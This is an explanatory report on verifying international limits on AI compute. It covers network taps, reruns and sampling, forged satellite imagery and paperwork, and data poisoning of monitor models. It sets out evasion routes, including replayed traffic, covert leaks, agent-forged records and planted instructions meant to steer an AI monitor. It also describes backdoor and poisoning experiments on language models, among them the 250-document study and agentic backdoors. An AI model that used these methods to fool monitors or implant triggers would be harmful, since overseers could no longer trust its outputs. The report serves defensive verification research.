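Because power readings can't identify a job, the inspectorate also needs workload records, which list who ran each job, with which model, on which chips and for how long. These logs are the weakest evidence a data centre produces, because the operator writes them and can change them before an inspection. For example, an operator could train a model and later change the record to say that the chips were serving one.

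Some recent proposals still start from such logs. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for AI companies to publish regular, audited reports of how they use their computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a detailed version, in which each company would log its workloads and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, which an outside auditor would check.

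Dean and Larsen say this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong motive to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, but at the invented 100 MW site, an error of that size would be almost large enough to hide the forbidden training run. Their scheme also relies on legal penalties for false reports, which would not deter a company whose own government wanted it to cheat.

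### Fixing the record early

A commitment prevents late changes. The operator puts the record through a *hash function*, H, a published procedure that turns data of any length into a short number. Changing one character of the record changes the number completely, and there is no known practical way to find two records that give the same number. The operator sends the inspectorate

c = H(record, r)

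where r is a long random number that the operator keeps secret for now. Without r, the inspectorate could guess a short record, such as "hall 3, serving", and check the guess by hashing it. When the inspectorate later asks for the record, the operator reveals it along with r, and the inspectorate calculates c again.

The operator might also want to remove a record or slip one in. To prevent this, each commitment can include the one before it:

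cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ, rᵢ)

Any insertion or removal then changes every later commitment.

However, an operator can commit to a false entry. The design that researchers now discuss most therefore fingerprints the data moving through the site's network, which is harder to fake than a log.

### Copying the network traffic

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, written by Naci Cankaya at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this design step by step. The design divides the chips into groups, perhaps of a few hundred each at a site that only serves users. Each group can communicate with the outside only through links fitted with a *network tap*, a device that receives a copy of everything sent over the link.

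1. A user's prompt enters the group and the answer leaves by the same link, mixed with other traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in small pieces, without interpreting it, and sends the fingerprints to the inspectorate at once.
3. The operator keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, a list of which fingerprints belong to which job.
4. Later, the inspectorate picks some of the fingerprints at random. The operator has to deliver the matching traffic to a closed computing environment inside the data centre.
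5. Computers there check the traffic against the fingerprints, reassemble the prompt and answer, and run the declared model again to see whether it gives the same answer.
6. They check whether the agreement permitted the job and release a short result.

The prompts, answers and models never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

The tap is deliberately simple and nobody can reprogram it, which leaves few places for a fault or a hidden switch. The operator doesn't have to trust it either, because a fibre splitter gives the operator a copy of whatever the tap sends. The operator calculates the same hashes to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. The tap could still hide a message in the timing of its signals, so the operator's equipment forwards them at different times. The tap then gets a copy of the forwarded signals to check that the operator has not changed the hashes.

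### Running the job again

The closed environment contains at least three small computer clusters with different hardware and software. The operator, the inspectorate and a third party each trust a different cluster. All the clusters receive the same inputs, and no result leaves the environment unless their outputs match.

Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex to check fully. Under the draft's proposal, these chips would receive the prompt but not the operator's claimed answer, so a tampered chip could not repeat it. A much simpler computer would then compare the chips' answer with the claimed one.

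The rerun should match the original exactly, but this is difficult. Computers round their results as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and that can change a word in the answer. For an exact match, the operator has to record the type of chip, the model, the software, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has reproduced the arithmetic of a small model, Qwen3 4B, in this way, though the software is not yet efficient. The operator can also use software that always adds in the same order. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that this reduces performance by about 5%.

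A method called DiFR instead accepts small differences and tests statistically whether the declared model produced the answer. This is easier for the operator, but any difference that the test tolerates could carry some hidden information.

An operator fails the check if it cannot produce the traffic for a fingerprint or if the traffic it produces doesn't match. If the rerun gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate, because the cause might be a technical fault. They also have to investigate if the three clusters disagree.

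### What the operator could no longer do, and what it still could

The design rules out late edits, because edited traffic would not match its fingerprint. Selective deletion is risky, since the operator can't know which fingerprints the inspectorate will choose. A job invented afterwards would have no fingerprint from when it supposedly ran.

An operator might still fake a job before it is recorded by sending last week's prompts and stored answers through the tap again. A rerun would match the recorded answers, but the chips would have been free for other work. The draft suggests also collecting a value calculated from both the model's intermediate results and a fresh random number from the inspectorate, which could help here.

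Chips the state has hidden elsewhere have no tap and leave no fingerprints. Even in a monitored group, chips can work for weeks without sending anything out. The hidden run at the 100 MW site needs 5,000 chips, spread over more than ten groups, so it would probably have to send model updates through the taps. A smaller run might fit inside one group. The inspectorate would therefore also need to account for the chips' time or check their memory. To check memory, it fills the memory with random data and asks for randomly chosen pieces back within a short time limit, which shows that there was no room for anything else.

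Traffic could also bypass the taps, for example as radio signals or through the power cables. According to the draft, keeping such leaks below kilobits per second is much more realistic than stopping them completely. At one kilobit per second, copying out a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would take about 250 years. But the same leak could carry more than 10 million characters of text a day, so people outside could still secretly use a model already on the chips.

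According to the draft, the hardest violation to detect is the use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud, because every fingerprint and rerun would be correct. A person, or more likely an AI monitor inside the closed environment, would have to read the prompts and answers and judge their purpose. Hausenloy and Li have built a similar inspector from Anthropic's model Claude, but their demonstration classified chip telemetry, which is simpler than judging purpose. An AI monitor might also follow instructions that the operator has planted in the text it reads.

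### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction f of the records is false and the inspectorate checks n records at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a true record, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 0.1% of the records are false, 5,000 checks give about a 99.3% chance of detection. A 95% chance requires about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of records that are false. That is 300 checks if 1% of the records are false and 3,000 if 0.1% are.

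Checking 5,000 records works about as well for a billion records as for a million, so the inspectorate needs only a small closed environment. But 0.1% of a billion is a million, so at a large site even a small fraction of false records could hide a lot of work.

An operator could also hide a whole training run by logging it as one job among a million short requests, because 5,000 random checks would have only a 0.5% chance of landing on it. The inspectorate should therefore pick chip-hours at random instead of log entries. The hidden run takes up a tenth of the site's chip-hours, so 44 checks would have a 99% chance of landing on it, provided those chip-hours were in the records.

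### What breaks the formula

The formula covers only records that the inspectorate could have picked. If all the false records concern machines without a tap, f is zero in the pool it picks from, and no number of checks will find them. Lifland makes a similar point about limits on AI development in general, which a developer can get around by using computing power that nobody effectively monitors.

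A check may also fail to recognise a false record. If each check recognises one with probability s, the chance of catching at least one false record in n checks becomes 1 − (1 − sf)ⁿ, where f is the fraction of records that are false. False records may also be bunched together, and inspectors may have to open long stretches of neighbouring traffic because the simplest taps can't detect where one job ends and the next begins. If the false records fill whole stretches, checking fifty stretches of 100 records gives far less protection than checking 5,000 separate records.

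| Situation, with 0.1% of all records false and 5,000 records checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Every false record is in the pool and every check works | 99.3% |
| A check recognises a false record half the time | 92% |
| A check recognises a false record one time in ten | 39% |
| Inspectors open 50 stretches of 100 records, and the false records fill whole stretches | 5% |
| All the false records concern machines without a tap | 0% |

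Honest errors can be hard to distinguish from false records. If one honest record in 1,000 fails to reproduce, 5,000 checks at an honest site will produce about five mismatches. A site where another 0.1% of the records are false will produce about ten. If the inspectorate raises an alarm at ten or more, it will wrongly accuse an honest site about 3% of the time and catch the dishonest one only 54% of the time. Making reruns exact is therefore worth considerable effort.

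The operator also must not be able to predict which records the inspectorate will choose. The inspectorate should choose them only after receiving the fingerprints, using random numbers that the operator can't influence.

### Attestation, proofs of training and zero-knowledge proofs

With *on-chip attestation*, a chip would use a secret key installed at the factory to sign a statement of what software it is running, so no traffic would need to be copied. Some chips on sale can already do this because it helps protect customers' data. However, a government that obtained the keys, or persuaded the manufacturer to plant a fault, could make a chip sign false statements.

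The draft strongly advises against relying on chips that both sides would have to trust. It points out that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Other researchers have sabotaged a chip just by changing how impurities were distributed in the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

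A *proof of training* would be useful if an agreement limited training without banning it. The operator would commit to its code, its data and copies of the model saved during training. The inspectorate would then choose two saved copies and repeat the training between them. This is the least developed of these methods. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that there is no technical means of verifying training and that enforcement of today's computing thresholds relies on self-reporting. A proof of training also covers only runs that the operator has declared.

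A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical proof that a committed model produced a given output. It reveals nothing else about the model, so the inspectorate would not need computers of its own near the operator's secrets. The obstacle is computing time. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 *tokens* (words or parts of words). The pass itself should take such a chip about half a second, so the proof takes well over 1,000 times as long.

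Proving every request this way would take far too much computation, but proving a random sample may be practical. By the draft's calculation, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If none failed, the inspectorate could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests were false. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 chips, if the computation required keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests. But the proofs don't yet reproduce the original calculation exactly, because they work with whole numbers while AI chips use rounded decimals. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that recent governance studies describe zero-knowledge proofs as promising but impractical for the largest models.

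| Method | Maturity in late 2026 | What the inspectorate has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps and reruns | Pilot projects | That no traffic bypasses the taps, and that its own computers on the site are secure |
| On-chip attestation | On sale | The chip's manufacturer, suppliers and secret keys |
| Proof of training | Early research | That the operator declared every run, and the computers that repeat the sample |
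| Zero-knowledge proofs | Demonstrated on fairly small models | The mathematics and the software, and that the proof concerns the traffic that passed the tap |

### The prototypes of 2026

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, so its results should be more credible than those of a developer's own tests. The article gives no detection rates or running costs for either project. The draft sets a cost target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has shown that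 a complete system can meet it.

Other results suggest that much work remains. In an early test, Amodo took about 24 hours to wipe a rack's memory and prove that it had done so, and the process apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. *Fides*, which describes an open-source test version of a tap that hashes traffic, summarises Amodo's own progress report on 17 pieces of engineering work. It lists four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain, although these add up to 18.

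It is also unclear whether the fast links between AI chips can be split without amplifying the light afterwards, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. This matters most for monitoring training, which sends far more data between chips than serving does.

David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that workload verification tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could reopen once the tools were ready.

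Researchers disagree about what to build first. Many want to begin by verifying that chips are used only to serve permitted models, because serving is easier to check than training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, supports that work but warns against pursuing it alone, since a method for checking training would let some training continue under an agreement.

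Training and serving users are also hard to tell apart, because developers train models partly on answers that earlier versions have generated, and generating those answers looks much like serving users. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that developers could probably work around the existing prototypes because the checks are too loose. According to the paper, stronger measures could delay developers by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. These include accounting for more than 95% of the chips' computation and wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which is far beyond what Amodo's first test achieved.

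## Could generated satellite images and documents pass as evidence of compliance?

Network taps show what the chips send, but an inspectorate also has to know which buildings exist, how many chips are in them and who has worked on them. It would learn this from satellite images and ordinary paperwork, and generative AI can now produce convincing fakes of both.

The inspected state could attach a forged image to its declaration, for example one showing an empty field where a data centre is half built. It could also plant a forged image on social media, in a public map or in a commercial catalogue, where an AI monitor that searches open sources would find it. Or it could forge facility records, such as maintenance logs, invoices and floor plans, and submit them with its regular reports or when inspectors asked for them.

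### Early forgeries

The closest precedent for a forged submission concerns Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile shot down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014. Four days later, Russia's defence ministry showed six satellite photos to support its account of who was responsible. Bellingcat, a group of online investigators, examined two of them in *Forensic analysis of satellite images* (2015) and concluded that the ministry had falsified the dates. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California later noticed that a suspicious cloud hid part of one photo, and that two anti-aircraft weapons in another were sharper than the ground around them (Malay Mail (2016)).

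Dutch prosecutors asked Russia for the original files. According to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data*, they received only low-resolution copies, and in 2020 Russia replied that it had not kept the imagery of one of the locations. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by excluding any image submitted without its original file.

Those forgeries did not need AI. In 2021, researchers led by the University of Washington used AI to transfer the visual patterns of Beijing onto a map of a real neighbourhood in Tacoma, near Seattle. The university's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021) describes the risk that such fakes will spread.

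Cruder methods remain in use. In August 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle found that Yandex, a Russian technology company, had covered a missile site near St Petersburg with copied pieces of forest on its online map (Meduza's *Yandex digitally added forest to maps to hide Russian military sites* (2026)). The edit left visible seams and repeated patches of vegetation, according to The Insider's *Russian tech giant Yandex puts fake forest over satellite image*, and Western map services still showed the site. A less repetitive edit could have been harder to recognise from the image alone (Strick's *OSINT Field Notes #13* (2026)), but comparison with the Western maps would have exposed it just as easily.

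### The false images of 2025 and 2026

Doctored images exaggerating the damage from air strikes circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. The analyst Damien Symon checked several of them against recent satellite images. One supposedly showed bomb damage at Srinagar airport, but clear images from several other days showed no change there (NDTV's *Little to show post Operation Sindoor, Pakistan tries hard again*).

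Many more fakes appeared during the US-Israeli war with Iran in 2026. The New York Times identified over 110 AI-generated images and videos of all kinds in the first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. The best-known satellite fake came from the Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper, which published "before" and "after" pictures of an American radar supposedly destroyed in Qatar. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced the "before" picture to a Google Earth image of a US naval base in Bahrain, taken in February 2025. In the AI-generated "after" picture, a row of cars was still parked in the same positions (Dawn's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*). AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that the "after" picture also contained extra buildings and SynthID, an invisible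 watermark that Google's image generators add.

| False image | Who exposed it | Main signs |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb damage at Srinagar airport, 2025 | Damien Symon | Clear images from other days showed no damage |
| Destroyed US radar in Qatar, 2026 | DW, AAP, BBC Verify and others | Wrong country, unmoved cars, extra buildings, SynthID |
| Burning oil fields in Qatar, 2026 | DW | A visible AI watermark, and smoke that looked wrong for a view from orbit |
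| Burning refinery in Qatar, 2026 | DW | Nearly identical smoke plumes, posted by an account impersonating a Chinese satellite-analysis company |
| Aircraft silhouette painted on the ground in Iran as a decoy, 2026 | The analyst Tal Hagin, and AFP | Meaningless coordinates, SynthID |
| Burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger, 2026 | The satellite company Vantor | Vantor's own images of the airport |

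Most of these fakes were careless, and a government trying to deceive an inspectorate would take more care. It would also avoid generators that add a watermark, so the absence of a watermark would not prove that an image or document is genuine. As with the tampered sensors, the known cases are only the ones that somebody noticed.

In the Bahrain example, Iran really had attacked the base, and genuine satellite images showed damage, though not the damage in the fake. Inspectors who proved that an image of a data centre was forged would likewise still have to find out what was there.

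Planted images can also get past editors at established news outlets. The Decoder reports that Der Spiegel and other German outlets published AI-generated images they had received through an Iranian agency network. A monitor that trusted everything from such outlets would have accepted those images.

Fake satellite images have become very easy to make. On 30 July 2026 Google added a feature to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see there. Matt Korda, a nuclear-weapons researcher, used it to put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one. Google withdrew the feature the next day, saying it would add stronger safeguards (Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026)). An expert who spoke to NPR worried that governments will now find it easier to dismiss real satellite images as fake. For example, an inspected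 state could dismiss a genuine picture of an undeclared data centre.

### How well software detects the fakes

Researchers have trained programs to distinguish real satellite images from generated ones. The programs do very well on the kinds of fakes they were trained on and much worse on others.

In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of generated satellite images at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. They found that many of the fakes in older collections were poor and that each collection drew on few generators, although the collections are large (one, RSFAKE-1M, contains 500,000 fakes). Their own collection has only 18,410 images, but these come from eight recent generators and six sources of real images, and some are real images with local edits. They kept some generators and real sources out of the training data to test the detectors on unfamiliar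 material.

| Detector | Accuracy on familiar material | On new generators | On new generators and new sources of real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |

A fifth detector, UnivFD, scored only 63% to 70% on all three tests. The drop in the last column came from real images being labelled as fake. Co-Spy made this mistake on 46% of the real images from new sources, which would be a serious fault if a monitor used it to check pictures from a newly launched satellite.

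Training on the older collections gave worse results. When Arndt and colleagues trained the five detectors on RSFAKE-1M and tested them on the new collection, the detectors scored between 47% and 72%, where guessing would score 50%. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) describes a detector developed on about 134,000 images from two of these older collections, so good results on those images would not show that it could recognise newer fakes. Cao, Tu and colleagues note in *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) that detectors of AI-generated images in general still struggle with unfamiliar generators, even after training on large datasets.

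These error rates would overwhelm an inspectorate with false alarms, because nearly all the images it received would be genuine. On unfamiliar material, DINOv3-sup caught 72% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7% of the real images. If an inspectorate used it to screen 10,000 such images, ten of them forged, it would catch about seven forgeries but also flag about 700 genuine images, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

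A state hiding a data centre would probably remove one building from a real image rather than generate a whole landscape. Software that looks for local edits also does badly on unfamiliar examples. Researchers score it with F1, which is 1 if the software marks exactly the altered pixels and 0 if it marks none of them. TruFor, one such detector, scored 0.95 on the collection it was trained on and 0.27 on a new one. After training on the new collection, it scored 0.80 there but only 0.41 on the older one, whose edits came from different programs.

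Until recently, it took some skill to alter part of a satellite image convincingly. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) produced only 30 altered images in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, because a person had to choose a sensible place for each inserted object. This work would not discourage a government, since it might need only one image. Bo Zhao, who worked on the 2021 study, expects methods that look for visual flaws to become less reliable as fakes improve (ISS Tracker, *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, 2026).

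### Checks that do not depend on visual flaws

Inspectors can check a satellite image against facts that a forger does not control. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so inspectors can calculate whether the named satellite was in view of the site at the stated time, and from what angle. If the angle was 25° from vertical, the top of a 20-metre building should appear about 9 metres away from its base (20 × tan 25°). The image should also match what the satellite's camera can record. Soar Atlas' *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026) notes that fakes are often more detailed than commercial images. At 30 centimetres per pixel, about the finest resolution in NASA's *Vantor Archive Imagery Added to Satellite Data Explorer* (2026), a car is about 15 pixels long.

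Shadows give a check on the date:

shadow length = height of the building / tan(elevation of the sun)

Shadows could expose an old satellite image with a new date, because their length changes with the season and their direction with the time of day. At 40° north, a 20-metre building has a midday shadow of about 6 metres in late June and 40 metres in late December. But this check could miss a late April image redated to late August, because the sun follows almost the same path at both times of year. A careful forger can also calculate the right shadow for an object added to an image.

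Comparison with another satellite's image is much harder to defeat, because the forger would have to alter that image too. Radar satellites, which send out microwaves and measure the echoes, are particularly useful because they can image a building at night or through the kind of cloud that covered part of the Russian photo. In February 2026 a US intelligence agency ordered a commercial monitoring service from Vantor that combines ordinary and radar satellites (Oxford (2026), in *NGA taps Vantor for AI change detection from space*).

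Inspectors can also ask the satellite company for its original file and compare it with the copy they received. One such company, Vantor, has an archive going back to 1999. But the company's own file has sometimes been altered. In 2013 Hans Kristensen, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, bought an aerial image of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands and found that trees, fields and invented roads had replaced a weapons storage area. Dutch law required companies to obscure military sites, as the Federation's *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities* explains. An inspectorate would therefore want suppliers in at least two countries other than the inspected state.

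### What a signed image proves

C2PA is a technical standard for recording where a digital file came from, and the organisation behind it has the same name. It covers images, video, audio and documents. C2PA (2025) describes how a program attaches a signed record, called a Content Credential, to a file:

1. The program lists statements about the file, such as who created it and how someone has edited it.
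2. It adds a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, known as a hard binding.
3. It signs the whole record with a secret key. A certificate shows whom the key belongs to.
4. A separate time-stamping service can confirm that the file and its record existed at that moment.

A satellite company could sign an image before selling it, and an inspectorate could use the signature to check that a copy it received from a government matched the original. The signature covers a digital fingerprint of the image, which no longer matches if someone later removes a building.

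C2PA states that a valid credential does not mean the statements in it are true. If the inspected state forged an image and signed it with its own certificate, the credential would be valid but would prove only that the state had issued the image, so inspectors have to check who signed it. The signature would still be of some use, because the state could not later deny having submitted the image. The time-stamp shows that the file existed by a certain date, which rules out a later forgery, but an old photograph can carry a new time-stamp.

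Signing can also fail. Nikon revoked all the C2PA certificates it had issued after a user showed that its cameras could be made to sign false images (Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*). Many genuine files also have no credential, because the C2PA standard is voluntary.

### Forged paperwork

A language model can write a believable maintenance log or invoice in seconds, in the right format and technical language. A single document's appearance is therefore almost worthless as evidence, and inspectors have to rely on the connections between documents.

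Suppose the operator of the invented 100 MW site declares 45,000 of its 50,000 chips and hides the rest. It has to remove 5,000 serial numbers from its invoices, delivery notes and floor plans. If 5% of chips fail each year, it also has to conceal 250 failures a year. Each failure might be recorded in six places, such as the fault log, the technician's work order, the stock of spare parts and the warranty claim, which makes 1,500 entries. Clerks who missed one entry in 200 would leave seven or eight traces of the hidden chips.

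AI agents probably remove most of this protection. An agent could search every file for the hidden serial numbers, rewrite each entry, and check the results until it found no contradictions. It could start from the operator's real records and change as little as possible, so the usual typing mistakes and late entries would survive. Fewer people would also need to know about the forgery. The Soviet Union needed biologists and KGB officers to keep its two sets of whaling figures, and some of the biologists eventually exposed the deception. No published trial seems to have measured how quickly agents could forge a data centre's records, or how often inspectors would notice, so this is an inference from what the work involves.

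Agents help an operator much less with records that other people hold. If the chips came from abroad, the manufacturer has its own list of serial numbers. Inspectors could pick 30 numbers at random from the 50,000 on that list and ask to see the chips. The sample would include at least one hidden chip about 96% of the time, however consistent the operator's files were. The operator would then have to produce the chip or explain where it had gone. Inspectors can also compare a floor plan with the walls, and energy figures with their own meters. Early commitments help inspectors too, because the operator has to finish its forgery before it knows what they will ask for.

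The inspectorate can also use AI agents, and check every connection instead of a sample. But this favours the inspectorate only if it has outside records to compare with the operator's documents. If all the documents come from the operator, the operator's agents can run the same checks on an invented story and fix any contradictions they find before submitting it.

Submitted records may also contain text meant to steer a language model that reads them. Inspectors can defend against this by having the model treat everything in a record as data rather than instructions, and by limiting what the model can do. The model could copy dates, quantities and serial numbers into fixed fields for ordinary software to compare. The model should not be able to dismiss an alarm or close an inquiry, and inspectors should read a random selection of the original documents themselves.

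### Ordering an independent image

Submitting a forged satellite image is the least effective of these methods. The inspectorate can order its own image of the same place from a company or government that the inspected state does not control, so it doesn't have to decide whether the submitted image is genuine. To deceive the inspectorate, the state would have to corrupt that supplier or disguise the building itself. Ordering a new image also protects against many fakes planted online, if inspectors treat what they find there only as a reason to investigate.

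This works less well for past events. The prosecutors in the Flight 17 case bought images from 16, 20 and 21 July 2014, but their supplier had none of the launch site on the 17th, when the plane was shot down, and clouds covered the site on the next two days. They also explain that a satellite records only 10% to 30% of the time. A data centre is easier to photograph than a mobile missile launcher because it takes months to build and then stays in place, so a few cloudy days make little difference.

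Losing access to commercial images is a more serious concern. During the Iran war, the satellite company Planet Labs lengthened its delay in releasing images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder. An agreement would need contracts that guarantee access in a crisis, or satellites belonging to states on both sides.

Forged documents are a better option for a cheat than forged satellite images, because inspectors cannot order their own copy of last year's maintenance log. Unless a supplier, a customer or an earlier commitment preserves part of the true record, inspectors may have only the building and its staff to check the log against.

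## How much false training data does it take to corrupt a model?

A state could try to fool an AI monitor already in use with a forged image or document, or it could interfere earlier by poisoning the data the monitor learns from. The amount of false data needed depends heavily on the kind of model and on what the state wants the model to do. Successful experiments have used anywhere from 18 short recordings of a chip's power supply to about half a million documents.

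### A small example

Suppose an inspectorate trains a model to sort satellite images of industrial sites into "permitted" and "prohibited". A real model would work from the pixels, but this one uses only two facts about each site. Let c be 1 if the site has a large cooling plant and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be 1 if the roof has a row of skylights and 0 if it doesn't. The model calculates

score = −2 + 4c + wr

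probability that the site is prohibited = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Training adjusts the numbers in the first formula until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. In unfalsified data, skylights are unrelated to the labels, so w is about 0. The model then gives a site with a large cooling plant an 88% probability of being prohibited, and a site without one 12%.

Suppose someone adds images of prohibited sites with skylights, labelled "permitted". The model could fit them by giving less weight to cooling plants, but it would misclassify all the other prohibited sites. Making w negative fits the false labels without those errors. If w reaches −4, the model gives a prohibited site with skylights only a 12% probability of being prohibited, while its results for sites without skylights stay the same.

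If the data contains k of these false images and n honest images of prohibited sites with skylights, and no other site in the data has skylights, the best fit gives a site with skylights a probability of n/(n + k) of being prohibited. With 50 false images and 5 honest ones, the probability is 9%, even if the data also contains a million images of sites without skylights.

### General damage, targeted errors and backdoors

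The false images in this example create a backdoor, and the skylights are its *trigger*. A state might instead want *general degradation*, which makes the model worse at everything, or a *targeted error*, which makes it fail on one kind of site whatever the roof looks like.

General degradation is the easiest to notice. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares false labels alone with backdoors, using small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. The false labels visibly reduced the models' accuracy. The backdoors worked 97% to 100% of the time but reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 3.3 percentage points, even when a fifth of the data was poisoned.

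Clean data also dilutes general degradation. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text containing different shares of corrupted data. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. If ε is the corrupted share, they found that

relative increase in perplexity ≈ Cε^a

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. The damage therefore depends on the share of corrupted data, so an attacker would need more of it to damage a model with a larger training set.

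A targeted error can be hard to notice if it affects a rare category. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) trained a model to recognise vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings of Melbourne traffic. Only 2.7% of the recordings were of trucks. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, the model mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

This experiment needs repeating because some of its figures are inconsistent. Dahme reports relabelling 192 trucks at the highest dose, but gives the total in the training data as only about 182. Whatever the correct figures are, failing completely on one category cannot reduce overall accuracy by more than that category's share of the test. If 1% of the sites in a treaty monitor's test were prohibited, a monitor that missed all of them could still be 99% accurate. Inspectors would therefore have to measure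 accuracy separately for each category.

Even that would not reveal a backdoor unless the test images happened to include the trigger.

### False labels and true ones

In *Poison in the Well*, Lohn (2021) gives the example of a data collector who labels a picture of a fighter jet "passenger jet". False labels like this can corrupt a model, but someone who looks at the picture can see that the label is wrong.

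An attacker can also poison a model with correctly labelled data. Lohn describes an experiment in which researchers made tiny changes to pictures of frogs, still labelled as frogs, and the model then mistook planes for frogs. In the skylights example, the attacker could add many genuine, correctly labelled images of permitted sites with skylights. The model might then learn that skylights indicate a permitted site.

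Correct labels usually make the attack less effective. The model already rates these sites as probably permitted, so training on them changes w less. *HalluProbe* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off, in which backdoors made with correct labels are less effective but harder to detect.

### Altering an image at the time of use

An attacker can also leave the training data alone and alter the images that the trained model has to classify. In 2023 Farley and Katinas demonstrated this at Sandia in *Deep Deception*, using images of the cylinders that hold uranium hexafluoride, the form of uranium that enrichment plants process. They started with a highly accurate model and altered some of the images in ways that people could not see. The model misclassified every altered image.

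They also showed that a Fourier transform can detect such changes. It separates an image into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, which can reveal alterations that are invisible in the picture.

A host using this method against a monitor would have to alter each image after the camera takes it, and the camera's signature would reveal the change. Neither the signature nor the Fourier test would help against a poisoned model, because the image would be genuine. But a state that poisons a model has to act before training and may never find out whether the poisoning worked.

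### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) showed that at least some backdoors require a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, rather than a fixed percentage of a language model's training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

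The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter for each size, a standard amount, and also tried half and double that for the two smaller sizes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random and trained each combination three times, making 72 models in all.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when its input contained a certain phrase. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. They considered the backdoor successful if the phrase raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, a level at which the text was noticeably garbled.

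The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the largest model had needed the same share as the smallest, the attacker would have had to supply about 5,400 documents.

Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the backdoor made a model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5% and found that the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they gave finished models extra training so that a trigger would make them comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

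The skylights example suggests why the count matters more than the share. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does not contradict what the model has learned about the trigger. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned data. This would explain why they needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into the same step.

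### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers train a language model further before releasing it, and this might remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into a useful assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) tested this with a more dangerous backdoor, which made an AI agent run a harmful command. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then put each model through three stages of clean training.

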